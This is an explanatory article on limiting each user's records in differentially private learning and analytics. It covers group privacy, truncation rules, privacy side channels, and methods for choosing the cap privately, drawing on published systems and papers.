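# Removing records to limit each user's contribution in differentially private learning: bias and utility loss

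## Why protecting a person requires a limit on their records

In privacy-preserving machine learning, contribution bounding limits how much data any one person supplies to a training set. An organisation that trains a model on emails, chats or film ratings usually has only a few records from most people, but a small number of people supply a great many. To formally guarantee each person's privacy, the organisation has to add random noise during training, and the noise grows with the largest amount of data that one person could have supplied. The standard remedy is to cap the number of records per person and delete any above the cap. This lowers the noise, but it also shrinks the dataset and changes whose data the model learns from.

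### The guarantee and the noise it needs

Differential privacy (DP) is a formal guarantee about a randomised algorithm, which may do anything from counting records to training a neural network. Roughly, someone who sees the output should learn almost nothing that depends on whether any one person's data was included. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, gives the example of Alice, a known smoker. A private medical study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and an attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. DP permits this because the attacker would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study.

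Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ only in the data of one protected unit, which one of them contains and the other lacks. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits the factor by which one unit can change the probability of any outcome. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The original definition had no δ, which later work added as a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of protected units. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of private synthetic data, classifies ε up to 1 as strong protection and ε up to 10 as reasonable. Above 10, it describes the formal guarantee as close to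 worthless on its own.

How much noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity. The sensitivity Δf of a function f that returns a number is the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. The Laplace mechanism publishes f(D) plus a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, with density at y proportional to exp(−|y|/b). The noise scale b is also the average size of the error.

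The probability density of publishing a value t is proportional to exp(−|t − f(D)|/b) for one dataset and exp(−|t − f(D′)|/b) for its neighbour. The ratio of the two densities is at most exp(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b), which is at most exp(Δf/b). Setting b = Δf/ε makes this bound e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies DP with δ = 0. Noise is therefore proportional to sensitivity, so doubling the most that one unit can change the answer also doubles the average error.

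Suppose an analyst wants to publish how many emails in an archive mention a certain lawsuit. If the protected unit is a single email, adding or removing one changes the count by at most 1. At ε = 1, the average error is 1, whatever the size of the archive.

### One record or one person

The definition of differential privacy (DP) doesn't specify what unit to protect. Record-level DP protects one record, and user-level DP protects all of one user's records. The two are the same when each user supplies a single record, as much of the early theory assumed.

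Protecting each email may not protect a person who has written 5,000 of the emails in the archive, each with the same home address in the signature. Under record-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in one email. Removing it leaves 4,999 copies of the address, so a model can memorise the address and still satisfy the guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the same problem with a banking assistant, where a customer's account number may appear in many conversations. Under user-level DP, the neighbouring dataset lacks all 5,000 emails, and the output has to look nearly the same without them. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that most evaluations of private language models had treated each text record as the unit of privacy, which gives the weakest protection to the people with the most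 records.

The protection that a record-level guarantee leaves to a person with k records is weaker, but one can calculate it. The argument, known as group privacy, removes the records one at a time. Call the full dataset D₀, the dataset without the person's first record D₁, and so on down to D_k, which contains nothing from that person. Each dataset is a record-level neighbour of the next, so the inequality applies at every step:

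Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record thus becomes a guarantee of

(kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

for a user with k records. While ε grows in a straight line, δ grows exponentially. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each record, the formula gives:

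| Records from one user (k) | ε for the user | δ for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 13 | 2.6 |

Once δ reaches 1, the inequality is true of any algorithm, because no probability exceeds 1. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, says the guarantee becomes empty at about k = ln(1/δ)/ε, which is between 11 and 12 records here. So even a respectable record-level guarantee does not, by this argument, imply any protection for someone who supplied 13 emails, let alone 5,000.

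Conversely, an analyst can give a user with k records a guarantee of ε by running a record-level algorithm at ε/k, with a suitably smaller δ. For the lawsuit count, this means adding Laplace noise of scale k/ε. The same scale follows directly from the definition of sensitivity, because removing one user can change the count by k.

### What changes in model training

Unlike for a count, nobody has a useful formula for how far one record can shift a trained neural network. The usual solution is to control the data's influence at each step of training. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out DP-SGD, which has become the default algorithm for this. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, which repeatedly takes a small batch of records and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that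 increases its error on those records fastest. The parameters are then moved in the opposite direction. With a dataset of n records and an expected batch size of B, DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Form a batch by including each record independently with probability B/n.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed number C, scale it down to length C.
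4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average, and return to step 1.
6. After the last step, compute the total (ε, δ) for the whole run.

Gradients have no natural upper limit, so the algorithm clips each one to a length of at most C. Adding or removing one record then changes the sum in step 4 by at most C. This bound is the sum's sensitivity, and noise proportional to C is enough to mask the change. Random batches also strengthen privacy, because most steps don't use most of the records. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, with 1 per cent of the records in each batch, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the total privacy loss is ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 0.00001.

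That guarantee covers a single record. Clipping limits the length of each gradient to C, but not how many gradients come from the same person. If a user has k records in a batch, removing that user can change the sum by up to kC. When each batch contains about 1 per cent of the records, a user with 5,000 records has about 50 in a typical batch, and could by chance have many more.

The group-privacy formula overstates the privacy loss in this case, because it holds for any algorithm and does not use the way DP-SGD samples and adds noise. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports that earlier analyses required orders of magnitude more noise than DP-SGD needs. In the paper's analysis, ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records per user, rather than exponentially as in the generic calculation. This makes user-level training practical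 in cases where the formula would have ruled it out. A limit is still needed, because the analysis takes as an input the maximum number of records per user, which the procedure fixes before training starts.

### Why a few heavy contributors set the noise for everyone

If people supplied roughly equal amounts of data, the largest contribution would be close to the typical one, and noise sized for it would be tolerable. But real record counts tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of users supply far more than the rest. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) describes such distributions as extremely common, citing the number of films that people rate and the number of connections they have in a social network.

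Records are very unevenly distributed among users in the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from employees of the collapsed energy company that is commonly used to test private language models. Chua and colleagues treat each sender as one user. Their training set has 240,173 records from roughly 18,000 senders, with a mean of 13.2 records per sender, a median of 2 and a maximum of 5,049. The sender with the most records accounts for about 2 per cent of the data and has about 2,500 times as many records as the median sender.

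If the true answer to the lawsuit count is 3,000 and ε = 1, noise large enough to hide a sender with two emails has an average size of 2, which hardly affects the result. Noise large enough to hide the sender with the most emails has an average size of 5,049, which makes the published figure useless. Nearly all of that noise is needed to protect one person. That person can't be left unprotected, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for everyone, and Amin and colleagues suggest that protecting outliers is arguably the more important part of protecting privacy.

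Even noise of scale 5,049 would be too small. Sensitivity is a maximum over all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets, so it does not depend on who is in the dataset at hand. As Amin and colleagues explain, the noise must also cover users who might have chosen not to contribute, because otherwise an attacker could infer their absence.

Suppose the analyst sets the noise scale to the largest number of emails from any sender in the archive. The heaviest sender has 5,049 emails and the next-heaviest has 500. None of the 3,000 lawsuit emails came from the heaviest sender, so the true count is the same with or without that sender. With the heaviest sender in the archive, the scale is 5,049, and the analyst will publish a figure of −4,000 or lower about one time in eight. Without that sender, the scale is 500, and the probability of so low a figure is less than one in a million. Anyone who sees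 such a figure can therefore be almost certain that the heaviest sender was in the archive. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 300,000, while ε = 1 allows a factor of only about 2.7.

The analyst needs a bound on each person's contribution that holds for everyone who could have been in the data. Somebody might have sent 50,000 emails, or 5 million, so without a limit on what one user may add, a plain sum or count has infinite sensitivity and no finite amount of noise is enough. When the task is to train a model on a dataset of known size n, the only bound available in advance is n itself, because a single user could have supplied every record. Amin and colleagues show that the standard accuracy guarantees for private learning then become vacuous, and that collecting more data does not fix this.

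### What a cap costs

To bound each user's contribution, the analyst sets a cap τ and keeps at most τ records from each user, chosen by any rule. Every possible user, whether or not they are in the data, then accounts for at most τ records, so the sensitivity of a count falls from infinity to τ. At τ = 10 and ε = 1, the noise adds an average error of 10 to the lawsuit count.

Suppose 99 people supply two records each and one person supplies 802, for a total of 1,000. With a limit of τ = 10 records per person, the 99 keep everything and the heavy contributor keeps 10, so only 208 records remain and nearly four-fifths of the data is lost. If the records are independent, the sampling error of an average becomes about 2.2 times as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of records. This increase is in addition to the error from the privacy noise.

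The mix of users has also changed. The heavy contributor supplied 80 per cent of the original records but only 5 per cent of those that remain. This matters if the heavy contributor's records differ from everyone else's. Amin and colleagues call it a non-trivial concern because highly active users often behave differently from occasional ones. Somebody who sends thousands of work emails may be a lawyer or a trader whose messages look little like those of a colleague who wrote twice, and the capped data used to train the model will contain far less of the heavy contributor's kind of writing than the full archive.

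## How records are removed and what keeps the removal private

A cap of τ records per user does not determine which τ records to keep. The choice doesn't affect how much noise the algorithm needs, but it affects what the model learns about users who supplied more than τ records.

### What each rule keeps

The simplest rule is to keep each user's first τ records. If the email archive is in date order and τ = 10, only the ten oldest messages remain from the sender with 5,049, perhaps all from the same week. A model trained on the remaining messages learns how heavy senders used to write and misses any later change of job or topic. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution*, describe a private version of SQL, the standard language for database queries. They warn that taking the first rows can bias results, depending on where records are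 stored in the database.

The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless uses this rule when it publishes how often readers in each country view each Wikipedia page. In *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*, Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) explain that each reader's device flags the first ten distinct pages it loads in a day, and the servers count only flagged views. The published figures therefore under-count pages that heavy readers open later in the day. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people who work with these figures, describes the same filter.

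Per-user subsampling keeps a random selection of each user's records, which avoids favouring old ones. Wilson and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. It stores a user's first τ records, and each later record, the i-th, replaces a random stored one with probability τ/i. At the end, each of the user's m records has the same probability, τ/m, of remaining. The sample is representative of that user on average, but the combined sample overrepresents people who wrote few emails. At τ = 10, an email from someone who wrote twice is certain to remain, while an email from the heaviest sender has about a 1 in 500 chance.

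An analyst can also select records by content. Chua and colleagues tried keeping each user's longest or shortest records, and those with the highest or lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In BookSum, a collection of book summaries, they protected each book as if it were a user. Ten random summaries per book averaged 557 tokens (word fragments), compared with 818 for the ten longest and 338 for the ten shortest. In the Enron emails, the average perplexity was 215 under random selection and 1,124 when they kept the messages with the highest perplexity. Training on that selection exposes a model to far more unusual text than the senders typically wrote. Selecting by length made less difference in the emails, with averages of 275 tokens for the longest and 222 for the shortest. One likely reason is that half the senders have at most two emails, so the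 selection rule doesn't change which of their emails are kept.

### Capping categories instead of records

Some systems publish a table of counts, such as the number of searches for each recipe. A user who looks up 500 recipes can change 500 counts, so these systems cap the number of distinct categories, or keys, that one user may contribute to. *Plume* (Amin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Google uses for this. It keeps L random keys per user and discards the user's records under all other keys.

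Plume chooses by using a hash function (a fixed scrambling of the key's name) to put the keys in a different random order for each user, then keeping the first L. This suits datasets of trillions of records, which have to be spread over many machines. A user's order is the same on every machine, so machines that each hold part of the user's data can combine their lists and end up with the same L keys.

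The rule under-represents people with varied interests. With L = 10, someone who looked up 500 different recipes keeps only ten of them, while someone who always looked up lasagne loses nothing to the key cap. Recipes whose searches come mainly from people with varied tastes will therefore appear less popular than they are.

Users can also use up their allowance on keys that are never published. Plume withholds keys with too few users, because publishing a unique misspelling such as "kasagna" would reveal that a particular person was in the data. Suppose every user visits their own home and Times Square, and each can keep only one key (L = 1). About half the users keep their home, which Plume then withholds, so the count for Times Square is about half what it should be, however many users there are.

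Plume solves this by applying the cap twice. It uses the first capped dataset only to decide which keys are safe to publish. It then returns to the original data, discards all other keys, and caps each user again. In the example, every user's allowance now goes to Times Square. Amin and colleagues tested this by counting words in 3.8 million Reddit posts. The average relative error on published words was 27.3 per cent with one round of capping and 19.6 per cent with two. *DPSQL+* (2026), a more recent private SQL library, uses the same two-stage method.

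### Why truncation preserves the guarantee

The privacy argument for ordinary truncation requires only that the choice of which of a user's records to keep depends on that user's data alone. Let D_u be the records of user u, and K(D_u) the records that the rule keeps. The truncated dataset combines K(D_u) over all users. If user v leaves, D_u and K(D_u) stay the same for every other user, so the truncated dataset loses only K(D_v), which contains at most τ records. A training algorithm that protects any group of τ records therefore protects v.

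The argument also covers random rules. Write T_r for truncation with a particular set of random draws r, one for each possible user. For any fixed r, the truncated versions of neighbouring datasets D and D′ differ in at most τ records. If the training algorithm M gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for groups of τ records, then

Pr[M(T_r(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T_r(D′)) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality with D and D′ exchanged. Averaging both sides over r gives the guarantee for the whole procedure.

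So a rule may examine a user's records as closely as the analyst likes. Keeping the longest emails is safe because the ranking compares a sender's emails only with each other. Selecting emails by perplexity is safe in the experiments of Chua and colleagues because the scores come from the pre-trained model, before any training on the emails. If the scoring model had been trained on the emails, one sender's emails could change which of another sender's emails were kept.

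The cap also has to come after any step that multiplies records. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a join, which matches rows in one database table with rows in another and can turn one row into any number of rows. Chua and colleagues' preprocessing makes a separate record for each recipient of an email, so a message to 50 people becomes 50 records. If an analyst capped senders at ten messages before this step, a sender whose ten messages each went to 50 people would still end up with 500 records.

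### When one user affects another's records

A cap computed from the exact data breaks the condition. Suppose 50 users have 2 records each and 51 have 100 each, and the analyst sets τ to the median number of records per user, taking the lower middle value if there are two. The median is 100, so all 5,200 records stay. If one of the heavier users leaves, the median becomes 2 and only 200 records stay. One person's departure has removed 5,000 records from the truncated dataset, although no user had more than 100.

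Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, stress that such a cap invalidates the formal guarantee even if the leak seems harmless in practice. The same is true of a cap that an analyst picks after browsing the data. For example, the Plume paper chose values of L by comparing results with the exact counts, and acknowledges that this is not private. An analyst can preserve the guarantee by fixing the cap without consulting the data or by estimating it privately.

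Deduplication across users causes a similar problem. Suppose a filter goes through the archive in order and deletes any email that closely resembles one it has already kept. One person's template might closely resemble 200 later emails from other people that are too different from each other to count as duplicates. The filter deletes all 200 if the template is in the archive and keeps them all if it isn't, so removing one user can affect 200 records from other users. Capping each person's records afterward doesn't prevent this.

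*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that when records are deduplicated across users before training, the usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD seriously underestimates the true privacy loss. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) reports that an attack designed to exploit deduplication made the measured privacy parameter more than five times worse. Plain group privacy would have to allow for a change in every record, but Hu and colleagues derive a smaller extra privacy loss by using the number of records that preprocessing can alter when one input changes, and how much it can alter them. Deduplicating each user's records separately avoids the problem.

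When records have several owners, selection can't be done separately for each user. *It's My Data Too* (2025) and *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) propose methods for selecting records jointly.

### Why a fixed sampling rate is not a cap

Keeping each record independently with the same probability p leaves a user's contribution unbounded. It preserves the mix of users on average and reduces the expected contribution of a user with k records to pk, but all k records remain with probability p^k, and k has no limit. Wilson and colleagues reject simple random sampling for this reason.

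Keeping each record independently with probability p also discards far more records than truncation does. To bring the heaviest Enron sender down to an expected ten emails, p has to be about 0.2 per cent, which leaves roughly 480 of the 240,173 records. A sender with two emails then loses both more than 99 per cent of the time, and the heaviest sender still exceeds ten emails in about 42 per cent of draws. Truncation at τ = 10 always keeps between one and ten emails from each of the roughly 18,000 senders.

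The random batches in DP-SGD don't remove the need for a cap either, because the privacy calculation still depends on the largest possible number of records per user.

### Removing records and clipping values

Truncation limits how many records each user contributes, and clipping limits how much each record can affect the result. Suppose an analyst wants the total time that people spend on a website, and one visit appears in the log as a million seconds. Keeping at most ten visits per user could leave that entry in place. Clipping each visit to at most 3,600 seconds limits that entry, but a user could still have any number of visits. With both limits, one user can change the total by at most 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 seconds. Wilson and colleagues prove more generally that if at most C rows per user remain and each can change the result by at most M, the user-level sensitivity is at most CM.

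Systems that handle many records per user commonly limit both the number of records each user contributes and the value of each record. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) does both, and its limit on the number of records covers the entire data stream. In the Reddit test, Plume allowed each user 512 distinct words and at most eight uses of each, so one user could change the counts by up to 4,096 in total.

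DP-SGD already clips each gradient to length C, so a cap of τ records per user limits one user's effect on the sum to τC. Clipping keeps every record but understates those with large values or gradients, whereas truncation discards some records and leaves the rest unchanged. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that truncation has the advantage of happening before training. Standard software for record-level DP can then train the model without changes to its algorithm, although the noise calculation must account for τ records per user.

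### The need to know whose records are whose

To cap how many records a person contributes, an organisation must know which records are theirs. This conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal information than a task requires. Without the cap, the organisation could perhaps delete the account names, cookies or device numbers attached to the records. Amin and colleagues note in *Practical Considerations* that, in the extreme case, the organisation may have to keep these identifiers alongside the raw data for as long as the dataset exists.

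Wikimedia avoids this by having the reader's device do the counting. Wikimedia deliberately uses no identifier that connects one page view to another, so its servers can't link views to the same reader. The device sends only a yes-or-no flag with each view. It recognises repeat visits by storing scrambled versions of the page names in a cookie.

That solution was not available for older data, because after 90 days the Foundation keeps only hourly totals, which nobody can truncate by user. Adeleye and colleagues instead protect up to 300 page views per day for data up to 8 February 2017, and up to 30 per day from then until early February 2023. The earlier limit is higher because the logs used to record a view every time an editor refreshed a preview, so a long editing session could add many. Anyone who exceeded the limit has proportionally weaker protection.

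Even with identifiers, a cap protects an account or a device, which may not correspond to one person. Someone with three accounts can supply 3τ records. If the guarantee for each account is ε = 1 with δ = 0, group privacy gives that person the weaker guarantee of ε = 3. In the Enron experiments, a person who wrote from two addresses would count as two senders. A Wikipedia reader who clears their cookies gets a new allowance of ten pages.

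This weakness particularly affects people who try to protect their privacy. Amin and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a new private browsing session for each embarrassing website. Each session looks like a different user, so a system that treats each cookie as a separate person gives the least protection to someone who especially values privacy. Linking the sessions would fix the formal guarantee, but it would require the kind of tracking the person was trying to avoid. Ponomareva and colleagues accept that an organisation sometimes can't identify the same user across records, and recommend that it disclose any such compromise when it releases the results.

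## Choosing the limit on records per user

A higher cap on records per user discards fewer records but requires more noise. The best balance is easiest to find for a published total, because the errors from discarding records and from adding noise both have simple formulas.

### The best cap for a total

Suppose user i contributes an amount x_i, such as a number of film ratings, and the analyst wants the total for all users. Amin and colleagues reduce every contribution above τ to τ, add up the results, and add Laplace noise with an average size of τ/ε. The cap removes x_i − τ from each user above it and nothing from anyone else. The average error of the published total is therefore at most

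τ/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − τ).

Raising the cap τ by one unit adds 1/ε to the first term and restores one unit from every user above the cap. This lowers the bound as long as more than 1/ε users are above the cap. The bound is therefore smallest when τ equals the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution, where the brackets mean rounding up. At ε = 0.1, that is the tenth largest.

The true error is at least as large as the noise term and at least as large as the truncation term, so it is at least half their sum, which is the bound. The rule's cap therefore gives at most twice the error of the best possible cap.

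Take 100 users with 10 records each and one user with 1,000, for a true total of 2,000. The bound is as follows.

| ε | Cap of 10 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 + 990 = 1,090 | 10,000 + 0 = 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 + 990 = 1,000 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 + 990 = 995 | 500 + 0 = 500 |

At ε = 0.1, the lower cap is much better, although it still gives about 1,000 when the true value is 2,000. On the same data with a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 2), the rule sets the cap at the largest contribution, so the cap removes nothing.

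The rule depends on how many users are above the cap, not on how far above it they are. If the heaviest user had a million records, the best cap at ε = 0.1 would still be 10, even though the published total would leave out nearly all the records.

Amin and colleagues tested the rule on MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users. They estimated the total number of ratings with three different caps: the one given by the rule, the median number of ratings per user, and the 95th percentile. They averaged the error over 1,000 runs at each ε value tested, from about 0.00001 to 0.01. The rule's cap almost always gave a lower average error than the other two.

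A fixed quantile is right for only one value of ε. With 138,000 users, 6,900 are above the 95th percentile, so that limit matches the rule when 1/ε = 6,900, or ε ≈ 0.00014. The median matches it at ε ≈ 0.000014. At larger values of ε, a fixed quantile truncates too many users, and its error stops falling as ε increases because the missing ratings outweigh the noise. At smaller values, the noise dominates and the error grows in proportion to 1/ε.

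All these values are far below ε = 1, which already counts as strong protection. At ε = 1, the rule sets the cap at the most active user's count, so it discards no ratings. For a single total over many users, the main risk at ordinary privacy levels is therefore setting the cap too low. The median is a particularly poor default, although Abadi and colleagues suggested it for a related limit, the length at which DP-SGD clips gradients.

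The rule does not carry over directly to model training. Removing a record always lowers a count by one, but its effect on a model depends on how much the record differs from those that remain. In 2019, Amin and colleagues called it an open problem to find the best cap privately for general data.

### Estimating a quantile privately

The ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution is itself private information. Amin and colleagues point out that an analyst may know enough about similar datasets to guess a suitable cap, which causes no privacy loss. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate it with a private algorithm, which causes some. Privacy losses from successive releases add up, so analysts usually set a limit on the total, called the privacy budget, and use part of it to choose the cap and the rest to compute the result.

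The standard tool for this is the exponential mechanism, which chooses an output at random, with better outputs more likely. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2020) traces its use for quantiles to a paper by Smith, who credited the idea to McSherry and Talwar. The following algorithm estimates the p-quantile of the number of records per user, where p = 0.99 means the 99th percentile.

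1. Count each of the k users' records, lower any count above a preset maximum Λ to Λ, and sort the counts as c₁ ≤ … ≤ c_k. Set c₀ = 0 and c_(k+1) = Λ.
2. Give the gap between c_i and c_(i+1) the weight (c_(i+1) − c_i) · exp(−ε|i − pk|/2). Wide gaps and gaps close to the target rank pk get the most weight.
3. Pick a gap with probability proportional to its weight, and draw the cap uniformly from within it.

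Adding or removing one user changes any candidate's distance from the target rank by at most 1, so the candidate's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most that factor. The probability of any result therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as DP requires.

The estimate is imprecise when the budget is small. At ε = 0.1, a gap 20 ranks from the target still has 37 per cent of the weight of an equally wide gap at the target. An error of 20 ranks hardly matters near the middle of a large dataset, where users that far apart have nearly the same number of records, but it can matter a great deal among the heaviest contributors, where the rule for totals usually puts the cap.

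This can fail badly on the dataset of 101 users. Suppose the analyst wants the tenth-largest contribution, uses ε = 1 to find it, and sets Λ = 10,000. The correct answer is 10, but the algorithm returns a cap above 1,000 about 85 per cent of the time, because the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is about nine times as wide as the gap from 10 to 1,000 and only one rank farther from the target. Setting Λ = 1,000 would prevent this, but the analyst would have to know in advance that 1,000 was a sensible maximum.

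An analyst may want to compare several quantiles before choosing a cap. *Differentially Private Quantiles* (Gillenwater, Joseph and Kulesza, 2021) presents a version of the exponential mechanism that estimates them jointly. In the paper's experiments, this method was much more accurate than earlier ones, such as dividing the privacy budget among separate estimates.

### Using different people to set the cap

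A system can estimate the cap without using any of the privacy budget for the result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that produces private tables of counts and sums from data uploaded by people's devices. It randomly divides the uploads into two groups, estimates the caps from one, and computes the table from the other. Each upload enters only one of the two calculations, so both can use the full ε. However, the table omits the uploads used to estimate the caps. The system also protects each upload rather than each person, so someone who uploads repeatedly gets weaker protection.

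The system sets each cap at a private estimate of the 83rd percentile. The first group is large enough that the estimate has a 90 per cent chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd to limit the number of uploads needed for that accuracy, not to minimise the table's error. For a single total from a million uploads at ε = 1, an 83rd-percentile cap could truncate 170,000 uploads, while the rule for totals would truncate none. A lower cap makes more sense for a table with many categories, because each category needs its own noise.

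Cheu and colleagues also explain why the estimate has to be private even if nobody publishes the cap. Suppose Alice's upload counts towards either a "normal" category alone or both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 fake uploads that count towards one category and 17 that count towards both. Alice's upload is then at the 83rd percentile, so an exact calculation would set the cap at 1 if her upload counts only towards "normal" and at 2 if it counts towards both. The attacker knows what the other 99 uploads contain and can infer the cap from the amount of noise in the result.

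Automatic tuning is not yet universal. *DPSQL+*, the private SQL library, applies caps to every query but leaves automatic calibration to future work.

### When the right cap changes over time

When reports continue over time, the cap may need updating, and each new estimate uses more of the privacy budget. *Click Without Compromise* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents AdsBPC, a system that reports how many purchases or other desired actions result from adverts on each website. Advertisers want new figures every day, and the privacy guarantee has to cover everything a user does during the campaign. Each day has its own cap, r, and AdsBPC keeps only a user's first r actions that day. Its noise calculation allows for a user who reaches the cap every day.

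For the first seven days, AdsBPC estimates the cap r as a private 99th percentile. After that, it starts each day with the average of the previous seven caps and checks whether to change it. It raises the cap by 30 per cent if more than about 50 users exceed it, and lowers it by 20 per cent if fewer than about 50 users lie between the reduced cap and the current one. The checks use the sparse vector technique, which compares a series of noisy counts with a noisy threshold and uses privacy budget only when a count crosses it.

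Xiao and colleagues measure the privacy budget in ρ, the parameter of a variant of DP in which losses from successive releases simply add up. They set ρ = 1 for the campaign, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 8 at δ = 0.000001. They allocate 70 per cent of this budget to the published figures, 15 per cent to the seven quantile estimates combined, and 15 per cent to all the later checks.

On 31 days of data from the advertising company Criteo, with 1.6 million users, AdsBPC had an error of 18.2. The error measure is a weighted average over the daily running totals that gives the last day the most weight. With the same fixed cap every day, the error was 1,512 for a cap of 1, 18.2 for a cap of 3, and 40.6 for a cap of 6. AdsBPC's private procedure thus did as well as the best fixed cap, which an analyst could not have identified without looking at the data.

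Estimating a new quantile every day gave a much larger error, 79.1, because each of the 31 estimates had so little privacy budget that the caps were unreliable. Even with ten times the total budget, the error was still 32.7. The error also rose to 24.7 when half the budget went to finding caps, and to 24.2 when only a tenth did.

These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Xiao and colleagues used the budget shares, adjustment sizes and threshold that worked best among those they tried on the Criteo data. Another analyst would have to choose these settings without knowing which work best.

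### Caps for tables of counts

When the output is a table with d categories, every cell needs noise. Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*, extend the rule for totals to this case. They measure error as the sum of absolute errors across cells. If a user's counts may add up to at most τ, each cell gets Laplace noise of scale τ/ε, so the noise term becomes dτ/ε, while the truncation term stays the same. By the same reasoning, the sum of the two terms is smallest when the cap is the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest contribution, and the resulting error is at most twice the lowest error any cap can achieve.

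For a table of 1,000 words at ε = 1, this sets the cap at the number of records held by the 1,000th-largest contributor. A table with more categories needs a lower cap. With fewer than d/ε users, the error bound is smallest at a cap of zero, because a blank table has a lower guaranteed total error than a noisy one.

Most systems that allow a small δ use Gaussian noise, for which the best limit is no longer a quantile. Gaussian noise depends on the length of a user's list of counts, which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Someone who used one word 100 times has a list of length 100, while someone who used 100 words once each has a list of length 10. Liu and colleagues limit this length by scaling down all of a user's counts together. Raising the limit by one unit restores up to one count for the first person and up to ten for the second. The formula for the best limit therefore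 weights each user above the limit by their total count divided by the length of their list.

To find this limit privately, Liu and colleagues write the error bound as a function of the limit and minimise it with DP-SGD, which here adjusts a single number instead of a model's parameters. Their method guarantees an error at most twice that of the best limit, plus an extra amount for the private search. This extra amount grows with the largest limit the analyst considers and with the number of categories one user may contribute to.

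In experiments with tweets and with location check-ins, Liu and colleagues used ε = 0.1 to choose the limit and ε = 1 to release the table, for a total of 1.1. The privately chosen limit performed about as well as the one their formula gave when calculated without privacy. Choosing the limit with a private quantile, modelled on the rule for totals, gave noticeably higher errors.

### Tables with unknown categories

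Sometimes nobody can list the categories in advance. The possible words in a set of tweets include every misspelling and invented name, and adding noise to each one is impossible. Liu and colleagues' method for this case keeps at most τ randomly chosen records per user, adds noise to the count of each word that occurs, and publishes only the counts above a threshold. The threshold is

τ + (τ/ε) ln(τ/(2δ)).

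A higher cap now both increases the noise and raises the threshold, which removes more of the rarer words from the table.

The error no longer has a simple minimum, so the algorithm estimates an upper bound on the error for each candidate cap and chooses one with the exponential mechanism. The guarantee is weaker than for known categories. The error can be up to 12 ln(τ_max/(2δ)) times that of the best cap, plus an extra amount for making the choice privately, where τ_max is the largest possible contribution. With τ_max = 1,500 and δ = 0.000001, the paper's setting for 500,000 users, this factor is about 245.

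The measured results were far better than that guarantee. The table below gives the total error as a percentage of the total count, again with ε = 0.1 for the cap and ε = 1 for the counts. The median and 90th percentile are exact values, so those two columns don't include any error from estimating them privately.

| Data | Best cap | Private cap | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar users, 200 categories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
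| Simulated, varied users, 200 categories | 4.6 | 4.6 | 70.2 | 17.1 |
| Tweets, 100 words | 0.8 | 2.9 | 60.3 | 27.4 |
| Tweets, 1,000 words | 12.5 | 14.8 | 59.1 | 27.0 |

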